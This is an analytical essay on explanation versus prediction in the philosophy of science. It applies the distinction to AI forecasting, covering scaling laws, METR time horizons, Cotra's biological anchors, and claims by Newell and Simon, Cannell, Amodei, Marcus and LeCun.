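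By 1965, Hempel considered it an open question whether every adequate prediction is a potential explanation, but he continued to defend the other half of the thesis, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction.

### Explanations that predicted nothing

In 1959 Michael Scriven used examples from evolution to argue that we can explain events we couldn't have predicted. An organism's fitness depends on its environment, and biologists usually can't predict how the environment will change. Suppose a river shifts its course and floods a plain, and only the rodents that can swim survive. A biologist can explain afterwards why these rodents survived, but could not have predicted it without foreseeing the flood.

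Scriven also used the example of paresis, a form of paralysis with dementia. It develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Doctors explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection, although they would have been wrong to predict paresis when they first saw the patient. Hempel replied that the infection does not explain the paresis, any more than buying a lottery ticket explains winning the lottery.

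Each of them is right about a different contrast. The infection explains why this patient has paresis when a neighbour who never had syphilis does not. To predict paresis, a doctor would also need to know why this patient developed it when another patient with untreated syphilis did not, and the infection doesn't explain that. An explanation can therefore be complete for the question asked and still leave out information needed for a forecast.

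Hempel could insist that only a full deduction counts as an explanation. But according to Philip Kitcher, one of the main objections to Hempel is that people accept many statements as explanatory without being able to turn them into a deduction of the event.

### Conditional predictions

Some philosophers tried to repair the symmetry thesis. Suchting reformulated it in *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited* to avoid some of the criticisms. Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that philosophers have neglected the connection between explanation and prediction, and that an explanation is a tool for generating new predictions, but does not try to revive the thesis.

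This more modest view fits Scriven's example. The biologist could not have predicted that the swimmers would survive, only that they would be more likely to survive if there was a flood. An explanation supports predictions like this one, about what would happen if certain things changed.

Conditional predictions hold only over a certain range. Woodward calls a generalization invariant over the changes under which it continues to hold. If a spring stretches two centimetres for every kilogram hung from it, up to 10 kilograms, we can predict that it will stretch eight centimetres under four kilograms, but not that it will stretch a metre under 50, because that load would bend it permanently. Knowing the mechanism helps to locate the limit. Someone who has only hung small weights on the spring has no reason to expect the rule to fail, but an engineer who knows how strain moves the atoms in steel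 does.

Turning a conditional prediction into a forecast takes more information. Suppose we knew exactly how a barn owl locates sounds and wanted to predict where a particular owl will be facing in one minute. We would also need to know:

- the values of the parameters, such as the width of this owl's head and the speed of impulses along its delay lines;
- the initial conditions, including where the owl is facing now and whether it is hungry;
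- the future course of the inputs, meaning the sounds that will reach it during the next minute;
- whether the owl's hearing works the same way in tonight's wind as in the quiet rooms where researchers tested it.

The inputs are the hardest item to know, because they depend on what the mice do, which no amount of research on the owl's brain would reveal. People can also predict behavior they can't explain. A farmer who has noticed that the owl faces the barn every evening at nine can predict where it will face tonight without knowing anything about delay lines. AI forecasters are often in a similar position, working from regularities that nobody has fully explained.

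### Scaling laws

The most precise of these regularities are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. For a language model, the error is usually the loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97.

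Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

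They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It was more than four times the size of any model behind the fit. With their published constants, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16,

or about 1.94. Chinchilla did better on nearly everything than Gopher, a model with four times as many weights that had used the same computing power on less data. Hoffmann and his co-authors had expected this from their analysis, so scaling laws passed a demanding test.

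But the constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β had made the fit worse. The published uncertainty range was also far too narrow. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and his colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

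| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with 10 times the weights and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but diverge for larger models. With the original constants, a model with ten times as many weights and tokens would have a loss of 1.81, slightly below the minimum possible for any model under the new ones. The best use of computing power also differs. At Chinchilla's scale, it is about 70 tokens per weight under the original constants and about 20 under the new ones. Hoffmann and his co-authors had used 20 for Chinchilla because two other methods of analysis pointed to it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal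 Scaling* (2025) concludes that their advice on balancing size against data is robust.

Curves that fit the same training runs about equally well can give very different forecasts, even after the fitting program is corrected. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well as the usual procedure's choice. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in each set. The computing power needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Some of this difference arose because the usual procedure often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

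### Attempts to explain the exponents

A scaling law is a better guide than a barometer because it can predict what will happen if someone intervenes. For example, a developer who trains on more data gets a lower loss. But the law does not identify what produces this regularity, and in that respect it is like the equations that Craver called a phenomenal model of the nerve impulse.

The form of the equation has some theoretical support. Hoffmann and colleagues derived its three terms by separating the sources of a model's error. They cite results that would make the exponent α about 1/2 for a simple two-layer network and the exponent β at most 1/2. Their fitted values were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so this kind of theory explains why the loss falls but not how fast.

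In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a more specific theory, in which a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose it needs the kth most common piece with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Once it has learned the first n pieces, the missing ones add a loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the number of weights, this gives the second term of the formula. With limited data, the network learns only the pieces that appear often enough in that data, so n grows in proportion to D^(1/(1+α)). The data exponent β should therefore be α/(1 + α).

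Under the theory, the original fit's α of 0.34 implies a β of about 0.25, which is not far from the fitted 0.28. The re-estimated α implies a β of 0.26, but the re-estimated β is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The theory therefore matched the original, incorrect constants better than the re-estimated ones. The comparison is rough because the theory is deliberately simple, but it illustrates how hard it is to explain a number that researchers have not yet measured well.

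A good explanation of the exponents would help forecasters by showing what could change them. For instance, if Michaud's theory were right, the exponents would depend on how unevenly a network needs different pieces of knowledge, so a new kind of training data could change them. Forecasters now know the range mostly from experience. Hoffmann and his co-authors found similar scaling on web pages and computer code, and suggested that their results do not depend on the dataset as long as a model sees each text only once. They also noticed a slight curve where their analysis assumed a straight line, which made projections from small models differ from those from large ones, and they left this for future work.

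### From loss to tasks

Most people want to know whether a model will be able to answer medical questions or repair a program, which is harder to predict than the model's loss.

One reason is that a model's loss depends only on the probability it gives the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces how this affects multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 5% and "Sydney" 8%. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.0 to 2.3, but the larger model still answers "Sydney". To predict its score, we would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

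Strict scoring can also make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. On a ten-step problem where every step must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds only 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes earlier research in which accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below some threshold. It also cites a finding that accuracy can be predicted from loss, but only as an average over many carefully selected tasks.

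Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), models of different sizes with the same loss tend to do equally well on tasks, but the relationship is "far from absolute", and a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) shows that models with the same loss can score differently depending on their size and on how the size of the adjustments varied during training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites one study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and a more encouraging one in which loss tracked capability across changes in size and architecture as long as the training data stayed the same.

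That condition is easy to meet in an experiment but harder to meet in a forecast, because developers change their data from one model to the next. An average loss can also hide particular weaknesses, such as the trouble Gao's network had with long nested lists.

### METR's time horizons

Some forecasters extend a trend in task performance itself, which avoids the step from loss to tasks. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. For each model, it fits a curve to the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons of several models, including 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024),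 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

When Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, they found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates using more tasks, and obtained a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Starting from 12 hours, two more years of growth would give:

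| Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 138 hours | 3.5 |
| 131 days | 571 hours | 14 |
| 89 days | 3,534 hours | 88 |

So forecasts based on the same measure range from a few weeks of work to nearly two years. The right line to extend depends on whether whatever sped up progress after 2023 will continue, and the data alone don't show what that was.

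Cotra (2026) describes making this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she guessed 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 5 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks hard enough to show what the model could not do. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artifact.

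The data give even less evidence about when the trend will slow down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* considers fitting a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects this because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose an exponential curve has reached 10 hours. A logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 100 hours would be at about 9.1 hours, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be at about 9.9. No current measurement could distinguish these values. By the time the exponential reached 1,000 hours, the two logistic curves would be at about 91 and 500 hours.

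Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This might account for some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1. It can't account for the 18-fold rise in the 14 months after o1, because o1's horizon was already above 30 minutes.

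### Outside the range of the tests

METR's trend comes mainly from software tasks that a computer can score automatically, so extending the trend to other work assumes that it holds there. METR warns that its tasks are less messy than most jobs, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker where the work called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. This means that the time horizon on software tasks is a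 poor guide to the level of models' judgment. It doesn't show that judgment is improving slowly, which would take measurements at several dates.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. This is well below what METR's chart would suggest, since Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

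Naam has a good case about the level, though the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides realism. His case about growth is less clear. It relies on the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and the agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

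### The forecaster's reply

Forecasters can reply that trends are still worth using, because many, such as Moore's law, have held for a long time without anyone explaining them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recalls that Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue, and that the observation held up for more than 50 years. People who demanded an explanation before believing it would have been wrong for decades. Cotra, too, seems to have erred by trusting a recent trend too little.

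Moore's law is a good reply to anyone who thinks that forecasting requires a mechanism, but it had to be revised. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to two, which makes an enormous difference over a few decades. People also tend to remember the trends that lasted. For many years processor clock speeds rose along with transistor counts, and in 2000 both trends looked equally secure. A few years later clock speeds levelled off, while transistor counts kept growing.

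In that case engineers knew something about the mechanism. Robert Dennard and colleagues had explained in 1974 that smaller transistors can switch faster without overheating the chip, provided that their voltage falls as they shrink. Once current leakage kept the voltage from falling much further, engineers had reason to expect clock speeds to stall even if chips could still hold more transistors. They could not have predicted the exact year from this, but they could have identified clock speed as the curve more likely to flatten.

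METR has tried to find a cause of this kind for recent progress in AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes its estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If so, forecasters should focus less on which years to fit and more on how far AI can continue to speed up research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters outside the two organizations therefore cannot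 check the explanation.

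## Forecasts of AI drawn from a claimed general mechanism

METR looked for the cause of a trend that forecasters were already extending. Other forecasters claim to know the general mechanism of intelligence, treat what remains as detail, and infer that machines will reach some level of ability by a certain time. People have made such forecasts since 1957, with a different mechanism each time, and critics have replied that the proposed mechanism lacks something essential.

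### Kuhn's paradigms

Both sides often talk about a "paradigm", a word the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made popular in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn's central idea was that scientists in normal periods adhere to a paradigm, which gives them puzzles to solve. Kuhn used the word in several senses. Sometimes he meant a single solved problem that scientists imitate when solving new ones. In the broadest sense, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he meant the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists' daily work, which he later called a "disciplinary matrix". People who say that AI has found its paradigm usually mean something like this broadest sense.

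Scientists who share a paradigm assume that its methods will solve their remaining puzzles. If someone fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist, not the theory. This is often sensible. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later noticed that Mercury's orbit also shifts more than Newton's theory predicts, and again proposed an unknown planet. The modern figure for the excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century. Nobody found the planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with a new theory of gravity.

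Le Verrier could not have known that he was missing a planet in the first case and a theory in the second. Accepting a paradigm gave him a reason to keep trying, but he couldn't tell from it which puzzles he would solve, or when. It is also unclear how well Kuhn's account fits AI, because he was writing about the natural sciences and did not see the same pattern in the social sciences.

### Newell and Simon

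In November 1957 Herbert Simon told operations researchers at a banquet in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. He had prepared the lecture with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They proposed heuristic search as the mechanism, in which a program tries possible steps towards a solution and uses rules of thumb to decide which are worth trying. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs in logic this way.

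Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of the lecture. Simon claimed to have only "the elements of a theory" and warned that successful programs were still very few. He then predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
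- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements.

The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second, so Simon and Newell were roughly right about the mechanism. They had set aside how much searching it would take and how much work it would be to write good rules for judging positions. On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for about 60 years, although people, not the program, had proposed it. The prediction about music is too vague to score.

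Newell and Simon's forecast about psychology fared better. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they reported that models which manipulate symbols dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory. But this was nearly 20 years after the lecture, and it covered only some of psychology.

Newell and Simon also stated their general claim more carefully in the 1976 paper. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds patterns, called symbols, arranges them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system "has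 the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

Newell and Simon called this a law of qualitative structure, and compared it to the doctrine that living things are made of cells and to the germ theory of disease. Such laws are short and general, and scientists work out the specifics later. The cell doctrine, for example, did not originally include the nucleus or the membrane. Newell and Simon pointed out that the germ theory remained important even though many diseases turned out not to be caused by germs, because doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for.

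The comparison with germ theory is a good defence of general knowledge, but it also shows why a general law is a poor basis for predicting a date. Robert Koch went beyond the general theory in 1882 by identifying the particular bacterium that causes tuberculosis, but doctors had no effective drug against it until the 1940s. Similarly, Newell and Simon's claim that a large enough symbol system "can be organized further" to be intelligent leaves open how to organize it and how long finding out would take.

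Their evidence was that programs could do a growing range of tasks, that symbolic models fitted human behaviour, and that nobody had an equally specific rival hypothesis. They added that if the hypothesis had limits, these had "not yet become apparent". One of their own programs, the General Problem Solver, set the paradigm for AI research for almost a decade, but its limits did become apparent. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibility that kept such models from becoming a general theory of the mind.

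It is harder to say whether the hypothesis itself has failed. Programmers did not build today's language models out of explicit symbols, which counts against the claim that symbols are necessary. But Newell and Simon said only that an intelligent system would "prove upon analysis" to be a symbol system, and researchers who look for an algorithm's variables in a network's activity sometimes find them. The claim that symbols are sufficient is even harder to refute, because someone might still find the right way to organize them.

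### Cannell's universal learning machine

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes online about AI and neuroscience, proposed a very different mechanism. He described the brain as a universal learning machine that learns almost all of its important mental algorithms. In his account, only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture and a few simple circuits are innate. He was arguing against the view that evolution equipped the brain with many specialized modules.

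Cannell's evidence included experiments that redirected signals from a ferret's eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part then developed features typical of visual cortex. Some blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes use "visual" cortex to process the echoes. He also pointed to deep learning, where simple learning rules and fast hardware had begun to beat hand-designed systems. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, could arrive around the time that artificial networks matched the brain's computing power, and that this might be surprisingly soon.

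One commenter objected that rewired regions work less well than the usual ones, that the same regions specialize in the same tasks from one person to the next, and that a newborn horse can walk within hours. The commenter also described a pattern in the history of AI in which someone claims that the currently fashionable technique is how the brain works and that only the details are missing, and a few years later the brain seems to work some other way.

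Cannell replied that he had described the brain as one example of a very general kind of learning machine, and any practical AGI as another. He had not said that deep learning is how the brain works. This answers the charge of following fashion, but it makes the claim less useful for forecasting. The category would include any AGI, whatever its design, so we can't use it to judge how close anyone is to building one. Cannell also set aside some details, including the brain's learning rule. He agreed that the method used to train artificial networks was biologically implausible and thought that an alternative, called target propagation, was promising, though confirming it might take decades.

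In 2022 Cannell gave a formula and a date. For networks with good enough architectures and learning algorithms, he proposed, capability is roughly proportional to

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps in the system's training, or in the animal's life so far. For a raven, he assumed 2 × 10¹² synapses operating 100 times a second for 10⁸ seconds (about three years), so P is 2 × 10²². For a person he took the brain to be worth about 10¹⁶ operations a second on current hardware, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so P is 10²⁵. His list included these estimates:

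| System | P (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (image classifier, 2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo (Go program, 2016) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (language model, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |
| Computers mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, 2018–2022 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Cannell extrapolated the growth of training computation and expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032. He put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 75%. He wrote that new algorithms might be necessary but would rarely hold back progress, because ideas are cheap compared with hardware.

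The last row of the table shows how much the condition about architectures and algorithms matters. The Ethereum computers performed 5,000 times as many operations as a human brain does in 30 years, but learned nothing because they were not running a learning algorithm. Cannell included them knowingly, and they do not contradict his formula. But the formula gives no way to tell whether an algorithm is good enough, which is the part of the mechanism a sceptic would ask about.

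His list is also weaker evidence than it looks because it contains only successful systems, and most of them do such different things that no test could rank them by intelligence. AlphaGo comes between a lizard and a cat because of its P, but nobody can say whether its intelligence belongs there.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice Cannell's figure for a person. Yet its time horizon on METR's software tasks was 4 minutes. Cannell allowed for an error of about a factor of ten and said that reaching the brain's P makes AGI possible rather than certain. GPT-4's result therefore counts against a close proportionality between P and capability, but it does not refute a forecast that runs until 2032.

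### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used some of the same elements but treated the uncertain ones explicitly. Its general mechanism was that, with enough computation, someone could train a transformative AI using roughly present methods. Cotra then had to estimate how much computation this would take and when developers could afford it.

*Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains one way to reach the first number. Suppose a model that matches the brain needs about 10¹⁵ weights, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Extrapolation from past projects suggests that training it would take about H × 10³⁰ operations, where H is the "horizon", roughly the number of seconds it takes to find out whether an action was a good one. The horizon is one second for a slot machine and might be ten years for founding a company. With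 a horizon of one day, or about 10⁵ seconds, training would take about 10³⁵ operations.

Nobody knew the right horizon, so Cotra used several. She also used other anchors, including all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Her weighted average of the results gave a forecast for AGI centred on the 2050s.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast using John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch's data. The key quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, where she had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year and it improved by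 about 200%.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, so reaching 10³⁵ means increasing effective compute by a factor of 10¹². A simple calculation, which assumes constant growth from 2020, shows how much the error matters:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expectations | 3.6 | 22 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress as in her main source | 4.7 | 18 |
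| Cotra's, with the observed algorithmic progress | 8.3 | 13 |
| All growth as observed | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra's own date was later than the first row suggests, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial rise. But correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the 22 years.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on the other three main components of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers had aimed directly at such narrow benchmarks and could not yet aim directly at a transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten reports later research which found that apparent progress can differ tenfold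 between an easy task and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, unlike advancing the frontier.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only suitable one available, so she had little room to choose. The reader answered that Cotra later moved her forecast earlier by making about five changes to the model, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that she had room to choose, but they don't show that pressure influenced her choices.

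Another objection is that Cotra based her forecast on training and left out test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering a question. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that much of the recent progress came from increasing test-time compute. Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4. One commenter replied that extra computation per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace training for long.

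The same post also objects to averaging guesses about something one does not understand. If an estimate multiplies five numbers and each is wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. The post accepts such estimates for questions like how effective malaria nets are, where every guess can be at least roughly right. The method fails if one of the guesses has no connection with the truth. Alexander notes that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same date. But someone who doubts that the brain is a good guide to how much computation training takes will doubt that anchor too.

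In *Biological Anchors External Review*, Lin raised the doubt more specifically, arguing that the architectures of 2022 might not scale to AGI at all. Lin also argued that the evolutionary anchor sets an upper limit only if someone can describe a space of designs that contains a workable one and is small enough to search, which nobody knew how to do.

These doubts are unresolved because nobody has yet built AGI. Alexander says that Cotra's date was about 20 years too late, but he is comparing it with what forecasters now expect. A later version of the model, using Epoch's figures, gives 2030, which he says matches "the current vibes". So events have tested the inputs to Cotra's model but not the step from effective compute to AGI. Her more modest conclusions depend on fewer estimates. One that Cold Takes lists is that AI models would reach roughly the size of the human brain within a decade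 or so.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He discussed it in February 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis is that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much. He listed seven:

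1. the amount of raw computation;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective function that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal;
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers in the calculation stable.

This is a training recipe, so it does not specify what mechanism the training will produce. Amodei said that he still held the hypothesis and had seen little that conflicted with it. He said that improvement from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, now seemed to follow the same pattern as improvement from predicting text.

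He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his remaining doubt was mostly about tasks where success is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Patel pressed Amodei on two differences between language models and people. Models train on trillions of words, far more than any person meets in a lifetime, and employees get better at a job over months in a way that models do not. Amodei called the first difference "a genuine puzzle" but guessed that it does not matter. He suggested that training might correspond to something between evolution and an individual's learning, since people inherit much of their brain's structure while a network starts from random numbers. As for learning on the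 job, he thought that broad training plus what a model can pick up from a long text might be enough, and that researchers had a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two anyway.

Patel, drawing on his understanding of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's views, objected that these may not be details. If developers have to build special practice environments to teach models to use a spreadsheet, the models may lack the core of human learning. Amodei answered that these environments are meant to produce generalization, as was the move from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. Both positions are reasonable, but neither follows from the list of seven factors, which would be equally true if a different kind of learner needed a thousand times less data.

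The list is also flexible. "An objective function that can keep scaling" covers reinforcement learning, so its success supports the hypothesis. But someone who accepted the list in 2017 could not have used it to predict which objectives would work, or in what year.

Amodei's record on specific forecasts is fairly good. Patel agreed that Amodei had been right three years earlier to expect systems that would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. But Patel had assumed that such systems would also automate large parts of office work, and they had not. Amodei's most striking forecast, that a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or perhaps 2027, is nearly due, and in February he said that it did not exist yet.

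### Claims that something essential is missing

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes have each argued that current methods lack something that more computation won't supply. These are also claims about a general mechanism, so they deserve the same scrutiny.

Marcus, a psychologist, thinks that the missing part is explicit operations on variables, like those that Newell and Simon put at the centre of the mind. In work published around 2000, he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them an odd number, they got the last digit wrong. A person would infer the rule "output equals input", but the networks had learned each digit separately, and for the last digit they had learned to always answer 0. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Later that year he made five checkable forecasts of what AI would not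 be able to do in 2029, which included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs.

The 2022 essay was wrong if read as a forecast that progress would soon stall. One relevant test is ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Inferring abstract rules from a few examples is close to what Marcus said such networks could not do. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that AI systems' scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

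Marcus replies that developers have been quietly adding symbols. Models now write and run ordinary computer programs while solving a problem, and in 2025 he argued that this vindicated him. His argument has some merit, and he was also right that models would keep making factual mistakes for years. But if letting a network use a programming language supplies what was missing, the obstacle was much smaller than "a wall" suggests.

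LeCun, who helped to invent the networks used for recognizing images, thinks that language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In 2022 he proposed an architecture that would learn to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the next word. He has also given a mathematical argument against language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

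(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The formula is right if errors are independent and can't be undone. But a model can notice a mistake and correct it later in the same answer, as models trained to reason at length do. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would be very hard to explain if e were fixed near one in a thousand.

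LeCun's specific predictions have had mixed results. In early 2022 he said that no model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models could soon answer correctly when asked about this. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use current language models as the central part of an AI system. That forecast isn't due until 2028 at the earliest, and ARC-AGI-2 is a weak test of it because the benchmark's coloured-grid puzzles don't involve the physical world.

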